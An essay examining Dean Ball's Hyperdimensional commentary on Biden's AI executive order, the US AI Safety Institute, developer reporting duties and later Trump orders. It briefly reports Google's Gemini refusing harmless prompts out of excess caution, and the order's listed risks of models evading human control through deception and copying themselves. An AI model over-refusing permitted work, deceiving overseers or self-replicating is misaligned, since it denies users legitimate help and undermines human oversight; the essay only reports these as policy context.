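# Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional on Biden's AI Executive Order and the US AI Safety Institute

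## The order, the institute and the newsletter

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main act of AI policy, on 30 October 2023. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body to test advanced AI models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the institute continued and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

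Dean W. Ball writes Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy with a classical-liberal outlook, roughly a preference for markets and limited government. He thought the Biden administration's definition of AI safety was hopelessly broad. In March 2025, he also argued that the government should keep the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and increase its funding. Judging these opinions requires deciding how broad federal AI safety policy should be, whether AI developers should have to report to the government, and what a federal testing body is for. Much depends on details of the order and the institute that are easy to get wrong, starting with whom the order bound.

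### What the order contained

An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It cannot make new law, so a President who wants to impose a duty on a private company must use a power that Congress has already granted. Most of Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to agencies rather than imposing duties on companies. It directed over 50 agencies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many of the technical actions fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department.

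The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles, the last being American leadership abroad. Its later sections turn the principles into tasks, most with deadlines. The table lists the domestic parts, with typical tasks from each.

| Part of the order | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| Safety and security (section 4) | NIST writes guidelines for testing AI models; the Energy Department builds tools to check models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers |
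| Innovation and competition (section 5) | The State Department speeds up visas for AI specialists; agencies use their powers to promote competition |
| Workers (section 6) | The Labor Department publishes principles for employers who use AI |
| Civil rights (section 7) | The Attorney General reports on AI in sentencing, parole and policing |
| Consumers, patients and students (section 8) | The health department sets up an AI task force |
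| Privacy (section 9) | NIST publishes guidelines on techniques for sharing data without exposing individuals |
| Government use (section 10) | The White House budget office tells agencies how they may use AI themselves |

The order's requirements for private companies are mainly in section 4.2. It told Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Both requirements relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring cloud-computing providers to report foreign customers who train large models on American machines, under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

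Other parts of the order put indirect pressure on companies. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require, as a condition of funding, that grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screen their orders. Officials also had to work the AI Risk Management Framework (RMF), NIST's voluntary guidance of January 2023, into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water, and then take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, and the order only encouraged them to act.

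The order imposed no new legal duty on an ordinary firm using AI to, for example, sort job applications. The firm could expect more official guidance and closer enforcement of the discrimination law that already applied to it. Whether that counts as light regulation depends on how much weight one gives to guidance, which Ball and his critics disagree about.

### Where the institute came from

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced AISI on 1 November 2023 while attending Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as Sandle and Shepardson reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (2023). The Department of Commerce (2023) put "At the Direction of President Biden" in the headline of its press release and said the institute would support the department's duties under the order Biden had signed that week.

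Given that packaging, reporters have unsurprisingly treated the institute as a product of the order. The day after the revocation, Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described AISI as created in the wake of the order, which is fair. But according to the article's summary line, Trump had reversed the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models", and a reader would naturally conclude that AISI had been abolished.

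It had not. The clearest correction is in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, which explains that Commerce created AISI inside NIST under powers the department had long held. The institute helped to carry out the order but did not legally depend on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that had campaigned for AISI, so it had an interest in this being true, but the order's text supports its account. Section 4.1, which sets out NIST's tasks on safety and testing, does not mention an institute. Five weeks after the revocation, AISI staff were still doing national-security work on frontier models, the most advanced ones, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

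The revocation removed much of the institute's stated reason for existing, and AISI had no statute to protect it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged Congress to authorise it permanently, after an earlier attempt in the House had failed. Because a department had set AISI up under its general powers, the same department could rename, shrink or close it. AISI was therefore politically exposed in January 2025, even though its legal status had not changed.

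The institute was also small. According to Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, NIST could move up to $10 million of its existing research money to launch AISI in fiscal year 2024. That was a little over one per cent of its research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. For 2025 the administration asked for another $47.7 million for AI work at NIST, covering AISI and other tasks under the order. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) put the staff at about 30, split between Washington and San Francisco. Money has stayed tight since. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, part of it a loan from another government fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

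NIST is not a regulator, as Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* notes, but this point is missing from many arguments about AISI. The institute had no power to demand a model from a company, block a release or fine anyone. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its plan in June 2024 in slides published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). AISI would test frontier models directly, looking first for capabilities that could threaten national security, and share its findings with the developers. It would also write guidance on testing and do its own research, for instance on interpreting what goes on inside a model.

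AISI needed a developer's consent to test a model before its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic gave theirs on 29 August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding that set terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. By that autumn, the Department of Commerce had reported one completed pre-release test of a new advanced model.

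The compulsory reports and the voluntary tests were separate. A developer that met the order's conditions had to report to Commerce whether or not it had dealt with AISI, while developers gave AISI models by agreement. The two were linked only in that companies were to report results from tests based on NIST's guidance once NIST had written it. Someone can consistently support one and oppose the other.

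### The repeal and what survived it

Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform. In the passage that The National (2026) quotes, they called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI innovation" and imposes "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders. As Frazier noted, however, he left in force another of Biden's AI orders, signed that same month, on energy for data centres.

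Trump issued the replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. The order, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reprints, calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, asked for an action plan to achieve this, and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Anything that hindered the new policy could be suspended or withdrawn. The budget office had 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use AI.

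By then Biden's order was almost fifteen months old and most of its deadlines had passed. In June 2024 Tabassi, then NIST's chief AI adviser, had presented a calendar on which the agency's last due date under the order was 26 January 2025, six days after the revocation. Much of the work was already public and would remain so without the order unless someone withdrew it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites as examples NIST's generative-AI companion to the RMF and an Energy Department set of tools for processing permits.

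The parts that lapsed were mostly those with legal force. The Congressional Research Service lists the reporting requirements for model developers and cluster owners as no longer in force. Commerce proposed a detailed rule on those reports in September 2024 and one for cloud providers in January 2024, but finished neither before Biden left office. A general freeze on new regulations, also dated 20 January, stopped both.

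The National AI Research Resource pilot, which lends computing power and data to researchers, lost its founding document when the order was revoked. But the pilot was scheduled to run until January 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expected existing projects to continue. The revocation did not change the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies had made to the Biden White House, because they were never part of the order, but nobody was there to enforce them.

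Two descriptions of the repeal fit the facts of January 2025. The order's opponents could say that they had removed a regulatory threat before it became rules. Its defenders could answer that there had been few rules to remove, and that the guidelines and the institute, which accounted for most of the order's practical effect, were still there.

### Dean Ball and Hyperdimensional

Ball started the newsletter on 9 January 2024, the day after a think tank turned him down for a job, as he recalls in the Foundation for American Innovation's *One Down, Many To Go* (2024). Biden had signed the order ten weeks earlier, so everything Ball wrote about it in Hyperdimensional concerns a policy already in place or, in some cases, already repealed.

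His worry predated the newsletter. In the same essay, he describes the first half of 2023 as a time of doom narratives and "shockingly broad assertions of state authority" over computing. He had spent a decade in think tanks watching planning and regulation, as he saw it, weaken the country's ability to build things in the physical world. He feared that AI would become the pretext for doing the same to software. The newsletter began with 40 subscribers and had more than 3,200 by the end of its first year.

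Ball stated his premises in the first post of Hyperdimensional. He thinks government exists mainly to keep its citizens secure, uphold the rule of law and protect property rights. He doubts that the state can make sure a general-purpose technology spreads in a wholly "beneficial" way, because he does not think anyone knows what the word concretely means there. He argues that societies work that out slowly and imperfectly. He also denies being a blind optimist and accepts that government has a role.

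Those premises support some parts of the order in the table and not others. A programme that tests models for help with biological weapons falls under keeping citizens secure. A programme to ensure that AI improves job quality or advances equity asks the state to decide what "beneficial" means, which Ball thinks it cannot do. So his later split verdict, against the breadth of the policy but for the testing body, could at least have been drawn from his first post. The premises may still be wrong, and someone who thinks protection from discrimination is as basic a duty of government as protection from attack will set the limits of government differently.

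Ball worked at the Manhattan Institute, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution before he turned to AI full time. He then became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* now lists him as a former fellow. In spring 2025, soon after defending AISI, he announced in Hyperdimensional that he had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser, and he stopped publishing regularly. He said his earlier essays did not represent the administration's policy.

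In that post he helped write America's AI Action Plan, which Trump's replacement order had called for and which was published in July 2025. Ball calls himself its "primary staff drafter" in *Biography*. The same page, which predates his current job, lists him as an adviser to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. After leaving government he joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and resumed the newsletter.

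On 6 July 2026 he joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures. His team works on the company's frontier AI policy, from legislative proposals to internal governance, according to Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. He said there and in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he joined because he no longer believed he could understand the frontier companies properly from outside one. He also wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit the newsletter, except on matters such as lawsuits and unreleased products.

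The job still gives him a stake in this subject. OpenAI signed one of AISI's two testing agreements and would be subject to any federal duty to report on frontier models. TNW (2026) remarked that his move makes it harder to distinguish the people who write the rules from those who benefit from them, though it acknowledged that Ball has often criticised AI firms. He wrote his essays of 2024 and early 2025 before working at the White House or OpenAI, so a reader can take them as the views of a think-tank scholar with a known philosophy. Since July 2026, he has been writing as an OpenAI employee about how governments should treat AI developers.

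## Did the Biden administration define AI safety too broadly?

Ball made his case most fully in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Hyperdimensional in November 2024, shortly after Trump's election victory. He was writing for people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, many of whom saw the result as a disaster because Trump had promised to repeal the order. Ball thought the Republicans were far better placed than the Democrats to take the major risks seriously, because the Democrats had tried to do too much at once.

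### "Everything is everything"

Ball accuses the Biden administration of "everything is everything" liberalism, his name for what the columnist Ezra Klein calls "Everything-Bagel" liberalism. He means the habit of using every government action to advance nearly all of the administration's other priorities. For example, a programme to build semiconductor factories in America also has to fight climate change, reduce racism and create union jobs. Ball thinks this habit probably helps explain why the administration was slow to build chargers for electric cars and to pay out its subsidies for chip factories, though he concedes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plant in Arizona seemed to be going well.

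He sees the same habit in AI policy. Officials who have to address every harm at once cannot decide which matter most, so they never get deep into hard technical problems such as alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. AI safety also becomes a cultural dispute. A Republican senator might support research on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but if the same programme also promotes racial equity and climate protection, the senator has to take a side on those too.

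Ball uses the RMF, NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk, as his example. In one passage he quotes, NIST sorts bias into three categories, "systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive", and says each can occur without prejudice or intent. Systemic bias can be present in datasets, in an organisation's practices and in the wider society that uses AI, while human-cognitive bias is "omnipresent" in decisions about AI systems. In another passage, NIST recommends that developers and corporate users consult trade associations, environmental groups, affected communities and several other kinds of people before they release or start using AI. The topics include civil liberties, equity, the planet and the economy. Ball paraphrases this advice as "talk to everyone about everything that could go wrong". A firm that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions could not tell from these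 passages which discussion to have first or how much consultation is enough.

He does not much mind any of this as voluntary advice. He writes that the RMF is "overbroad and unfocused", but so are a lot of government documents. He worries about legislators turning the advice into law. By his account, California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models, referred to the RMF, as did enacted or proposed laws on AI bias in Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas. Some of them treated it as a minimum standard for compliance. The burden on companies depends on the drafting, since a law can require them to follow the RMF or merely let them cite following it as a defence if they are accused of carelessness.

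Ball fears that AI rules will burden businesses with costly paperwork. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (March 2025), he describes Colorado's SB 205 as mainly requiring businesses that adopt AI to write long reports on how they tried to prevent every conceivable harm. In his account, businesses are better off writing longer reports because nobody knows what would satisfy the regulator. He cites an estimate that similar paperwork in the European Union adds 5 to 17 per cent to the cost of using AI in a company.

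Finally, Ball says the broad approach had already turned "a huge swath of Republicans" against AI safety, and that some of them wanted to abolish AISI. This would be a bad result for anyone worried mainly about pathogens or cyberattacks, because the tests they care about could disappear along with equity programmes they did not ask for.

Ball saw catastrophic risk as mostly theoretical so far and thought it called for scientific research rather than strict regulation in the near future. If somebody could persuade Republicans that this research was worthwhile, he thought, they might hire good technical people and work with the frontier companies. He thought Trump might listen, given the polls on AI and his closeness to Elon Musk. Ball thought the politics of a Republican government left room to concentrate on the biggest AI dangers, and that the politics of a Democratic one did not. He called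 this an opportunity rather than a prediction, and said it would take effort and probably compromise.

So a Trump administration that ignored the major risks would not prove Ball wrong. But he also claimed that the Democrats could not do focused work, and there is already evidence on that.

### The case for a broad order

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, helped shape Biden's approach to AI, which centred on people's rights. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, a statement that the think tank Center for American Progress put out, she argued that Trump's repeal would leave Americans unprotected from AI's harms and "therefore, unable to take up the benefits it might bring". She also linked protection to adoption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI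 safety*, citing surveys in which Americans' mistrust of AI is among the highest in the developed world.

This argument is awkward for Ball because he wants AI to spread, and on this view dealing with bias and fraud helps it do so. Suppose a patient loses treatment because of an insurer's faulty algorithm, or a job applicant suspects that software rejected her because of her race. Neither has much reason to welcome AI at the doctor's or at work, and government tests of whether the latest model can help someone make nerve agents won't reassure them. If enough people have such experiences, the technology spreads more slowly and voters demand harsher rules.

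Defenders can also point out that these harms are already happening. The order cites discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare" as something the country had seen, and warns of fraud and of workers losing their jobs. Ball admits that the catastrophic risks are mostly unobserved. A government that worked only on those risks would neglect people it could help today for the sake of dangers that may not arise.

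Ball's partial answer, from March 2025, is that most of the harms policymakers want to avoid are already illegal. Lending discrimination, for example, is illegal even when a lender uses an algorithm to do it. But the order took the same position, stating that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations", and much of what it asked for on civil rights and consumer protection was enforcement of existing law. The remaining dispute is over whether agencies needed a presidential instruction to apply old law to new software, which is a much smaller disagreement than the one about "everything".

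Agencies can still be focused under a long order. The Labor Department wrote principles for employers while the Energy Department built tools to test for nuclear and biological dangers, and Labor's work seems unlikely to have delayed Energy's. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agencies had finished their reports and that companies and states were using them. She also said the order built on themes from Trump's first term. Ball's point about priorities is more persuasive for NIST, which had to write guidance on subjects ranging from bias to biosecurity in a year when Congress cut its research budget.

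### The case for scrapping all of it

The Republican platform proposed to repeal the whole order, including the parts about weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the order's opponents objected to "woke" AI, as Ball expected, but others objected to regulation as such. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, warned in the summer of 2024 that America would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China moved ahead. Someone who holds this view can agree with Ball about breadth and still want no federal safety programme, because a narrow programme can grow, and a duty that begins with bioweapons makes it easier for officials to add others.

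Andreessen's criticism is a problem for Ball's account of why Republicans turned against AI safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Andreessen and other Trump backers attacked the government's scrutiny of the most powerful models. That part of the order was the most concerned with catastrophic risk and the least concerned with equity, so a narrow order would have drawn at least some of the same hostility. The order's breadth may have added to it, as the platform's phrase "radical left-wing ideas" suggests, but Ball offers no way to tell how much.

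Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, complained that the order "had a lot in it" but declined to name anything harmful. He said he strongly agreed with some parts.

### How broad was the order's idea of safety?

The order defines more than thirty terms, but "AI safety" is not one of them. Safety and security form the first of its eight principles, which lists dangers involving biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security. Workers, civil rights and consumers come under separate principles. The order also tells NIST to develop ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, and gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. On their own, these safety provisions resemble what Ball himself might have proposed.

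The categories do overlap. The order's definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, includes a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". So the same safety test could cover both toxin recipes and stereotypes. Under the safety principle, systems should also be "ethically developed", which could mean almost anything.

The order is more precise about a dual-use foundation model, the type of model whose developers had to report to the government. Such a model was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It also had to be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The order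 gives examples of the risks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or concealment

A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The definition gives weapons, cyberattack and loss of control only as examples, because the words "such as by" introduce the list. The text would have allowed an official to argue that a model able to disrupt financial markets threatened national economic security. But a model that merely ranked job applicants unfairly would have been very hard to fit under the definition. The definition covers an open-ended range of national dangers but not every social problem, and it is far narrower than the RMF.

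Biden had less to do with the RMF than Ball's essay implies. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) traces the framework to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed before Biden took office. NIST saw its task as helping organisations manage "the many risks of AI", in any sector and for any use. The framework had to be general because it was meant to serve hospitals, banks and software companies alike. It also lists safety as just one characteristic of trustworthy AI, separate from privacy and fairness.

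Still, NIST, not Congress, wrote the passages Ball quotes, and it published them in January 2023, two years into Biden's term. The order then gave the RMF more force through the guidelines for critical infrastructure, and it directed officials to try to make parts of those guidelines mandatory. That directive supports Ball's suspicion of "voluntary" guidance better than his state examples do, because a President does not control what a state legislature borrows from a federal agency.

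AISI is the best counterexample to the idea that Democrats couldn't do focused work on major risks. Biden's Commerce Department created it, and four months after the essay Ball was defending it because it did that kind of work.

### What Harris said, and what went wrong at Google

To support his argument, Ball writes that Vice President Kamala Harris described "things like deepfakes and facial recognition systems" as an existential threat. She spoke in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. As Becker's reported in *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*, she first discussed large-scale cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons, which she said were "without question" profound and demanded global action. She then discussed threats already causing harm, "which, to many people, also feel existential". Her examples, according to The National (2023),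 were people losing access to healthcare, facing threats that involve fake imagery, or going to prison because of faulty facial recognition.

Ball's version unfairly leaves out the word "feel" and the people who feel this way. Harris said that a wrongful prison sentence can ruin the life of the person serving it, which is hard to dispute, not that deepfakes might end humanity. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'* reported that she also argued that work on AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risks, including bias, discrimination and disinformation. That is very close to the broad definition Ball attributes to the administration, and it supports his claim better than anything in the order, so a fair quotation would have helped his case.

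His other example is weaker. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis. Ball wrote in March 2025 that critics could "correctly" say such things "stemmed directly from 'AI safety policy'". Google's explanation, in Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, was that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Google said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

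Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, does not mention government policy, but a company apologising for a blunder might not choose to bring up the White House. A hostile account, From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, claims that Google's own technical paper on Gemini documents a direct connection with Biden's order. Even if the paper does refer to the order, that would not show that the order caused the tuning, and the dates make this harder to believe. Google launched the feature in early February 2024, but NIST did not publish the generative-AI companion to the RMF that the order had requested until 26 July, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The original RMF was already available, but Google did not have to follow it.

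If "AI safety policy" means Google's own policy, Raghavan more or less confirms Ball's charge, since he describes the effort to show a range of people alongside the effort to block violent and sexual images. But Ball makes the remark straight after criticising the "Biden-era definition" of AI safety, so most readers would take it to be about the government, and there is little evidence for that claim.

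### Rewriting the RMF

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Ball helped to write, called for revising the RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (quoted in NIST 2026). By early December 2026, more than sixteen months later, NIST had not published a revised version, though it says one is in progress. NIST moved faster when Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, and by the next day it had changed most of the mentions on its AI programme page to "SI".

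If NIST carried out the instruction, it would meet only part of Ball's objection. It would have to remove three subjects, but bias in general is not one of them, so the passage on the three categories of bias could stay almost unchanged. The advice to consult nearly everyone could also stay, without its mention of the planet. Deleting topics that conservatives dislike might make Republicans trust the document more, which was one of Ball's aims, but a firm reading it would still not know which risks to deal with first.

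The plan as a whole is also long, with over 90 recommended actions, more than 25 of which name NIST, according to the same slides. The actions range from setting security standards for data centres to measuring how much AI raises productivity in fields such as farming. NIST is also to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Ball could fairly reply that most of these actions serve a single goal, American leadership in AI, and that they include the national-security testing he had hoped for. By March 2026, NIST was examining models for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemical and biological work. To that extent, the opportunity he described in 2024 was real, though the administration that took it up had cultural priorities of its own.

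## Should developers have to report to the federal government?

Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to make AI developers report information. The section dealt with weapons, hacking and theft rather than equity, so a critic who objected only to the order's breadth could have accepted it. The harder objection is to forcing developers to report, and to how officials might later use the information.

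### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 applied first to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model (roughly, a broadly capable model that could pose serious risks). They had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
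- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce any dangers

Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help with bioweapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require these tests, so a developer that had not run them had no results to report.

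Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

The order left Commerce to decide which models and clusters had to be reported, but it set temporary thresholds until then. Commerce proposed changes in September 2024.

| | The order's limits | Commerce's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
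| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | A separate survey, with the same limit |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |

A cluster at the order's limit can perform 10^20 operations a second, so at full use it would reach the model limit of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent of it, the same training run would take about 29 days. The biology limit is a thousand times lower, so the cluster would reach it in under 17 minutes at full use.

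Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, equates the cluster limit with about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate uses Nvidia's advertised speed, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity. Commerce's proposal excluded sparsity, so reaching the limit would take roughly twice as many chips.

These were high limits in 2023. The general threshold was about 318 times the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by the firm's calculation. A Biden official reportedly said the threshold was meant to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

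A compute threshold is a crude measure, because it measures computation rather than danger. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to stay just below it. But a developer knows roughly how much computing it is about to buy, so it can tell before training starts whether it will have to report, which it couldn't do if the threshold depended on the finished model's capabilities.

### A survey and an unfinished rule

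On 26 January 2024, before it had a formal rule, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it thought were developing such models or planning to. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to email Commerce each quarter if it had passed one of the limits or planned to within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

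Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies were over the limits and that the new survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a business that can afford a cluster of 50,000 chips.

The open-ended questions are a better reason to worry. Commerce's list of topics was not exhaustive, and it ended with "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. A company could not have known from the rule how much it might eventually have to disclose.

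Commerce took comments until 11 October 2024, but the rule was still unfinished when Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped it.

Nobody seems to have released a model above the general threshold while the order was in force. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after the revocation. This finding does not cover the lower biology threshold. The reporting duty could still have applied to Grok-3, because companies also had to report training they were planning, and the model came out so soon after the revocation that it was presumably at least in preparation before it.

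The threshold would have caught far more models by now. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Clusters have grown just as much, and the largest known data centre, by Epoch AI's count, had computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. The order told Commerce to review the limits regularly, and Commerce could have raised them. If it had not, a reporting duty meant for a handful of rich companies would have extended to many others without a vote.

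### Could the Defense Production Act support it?

The Defense Production Act lets the President demand reports from any person when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. This power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

Commerce based its case on that sentence. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and security software already use AI, so the defence industry will need the most capable models, and the government has to know who is developing them. Commerce said the government also has to know whether those models are reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could steal or tamper with them. It wanted the bioweapon and hacking results so that the government could prepare for enemies who use similar models. That purpose goes beyond surveying industry, but the act's definition of national defence includes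 homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

In *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, argues that Biden exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Mercatus Center, where Ball has also worked, published her brief. She says the power to demand reports exists to serve the act's main purpose, which is to ensure the supply of goods critical to the country's defence. Past presidents used the DPA for products such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and she thinks the reports were better suited to designing future regulation than to securing any product. She also says a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. The National Taxpayers Union's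 *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also calls the order an overreach.

Her point about future regulation is a good one. Quarterly reports on safety tests, with no end date, look more like supervision than like an industry study such as a one-off survey of who makes what.

She is less convincing when she says the duty rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias. The phrases she quotes as evidence come from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. Section 4.2 itself covers training, weights, clusters and a short list of dangerous abilities, and it cites national defence. Its closest link to bias is the order's broad definition of red-teaming.

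Mehra would also let the government require a good deal of AI companies. She expects courts would defer to a president who made them disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She even suggests using the DPA to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on American networks, which is more intrusive than requiring a report. So she objects mainly to how Biden justified the reporting duty. No court had settled the matter when Trump revoked the order.

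### What Ball would have instead

Ball does not seem to have written about the DPA reporting duty at any length in Hyperdimensional. He made his case against regulating frontier models mostly during the debate over California's SB 1047, which he attacked in a 2024 post called "California's Effort to Strangle AI". Like Section 4.2 of the executive order, the bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it added safety requirements and fines for failing to meet them, as *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains. Section 4.2 only required developers to report information, so some of Ball's objections to the bill do not apply to the reporting duty.

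One of Ball's warnings does apply to the reporting requirement in Section 4.2 of Biden's order. He and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that new regulators go looking for things to regulate. *Guide to SB 1047* imagines a phone call in which California's governor wants to shut down a chatbot over a piece of misinformation, and his attorney general has to remind him that the bill covers only catastrophic harm. Section 4.2 gave officials some room to widen their reach, since it let the Commerce Department redefine which models and computing clusters were covered.

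Ball gave a more general reason in an interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", and that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement that would bring about the future people were trying to avoid. He still called AI-assisted bioweapon research a real threat. But a government can react only to what it knows about, and a developer may know about a dangerous ability months before anyone outside the company does.

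Ball would instead have developers publish their safety plans, so that researchers, journalists and customers could compare a company's behaviour with its promises. The law would protect employees who report wrongdoing, including broken promises. This approach would not give officials a private channel for pressuring the company.

California has since adopted a version of this in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The revenue test addresses one weakness of using a compute threshold alone, which would cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

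Publication can't replace everything in section 4.2, though, because a company should not publish exactly how it guards its weights or what its model got right about pathogens. Commerce promised to keep the reports confidential for this sort of reason. Under Ball's proposal, the public would learn more than under the order, but the government would not receive some of the information a defence official would most want.

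### Trump's testing order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that it was nearly identical to a draft Trump had abruptly shelved in late May. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

The text, published as the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the system, including a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and would work with officials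 to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in its section on this system authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ball was not reassured, and in posts that *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reprints, he wrote that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He called it "egregious" that the details would be classified, because most staff at AI companies lack security clearance and would not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. But he considered the order only a "small-medium sized" mistake. He wrote this about a month before he joined OpenAI, which the order affects.

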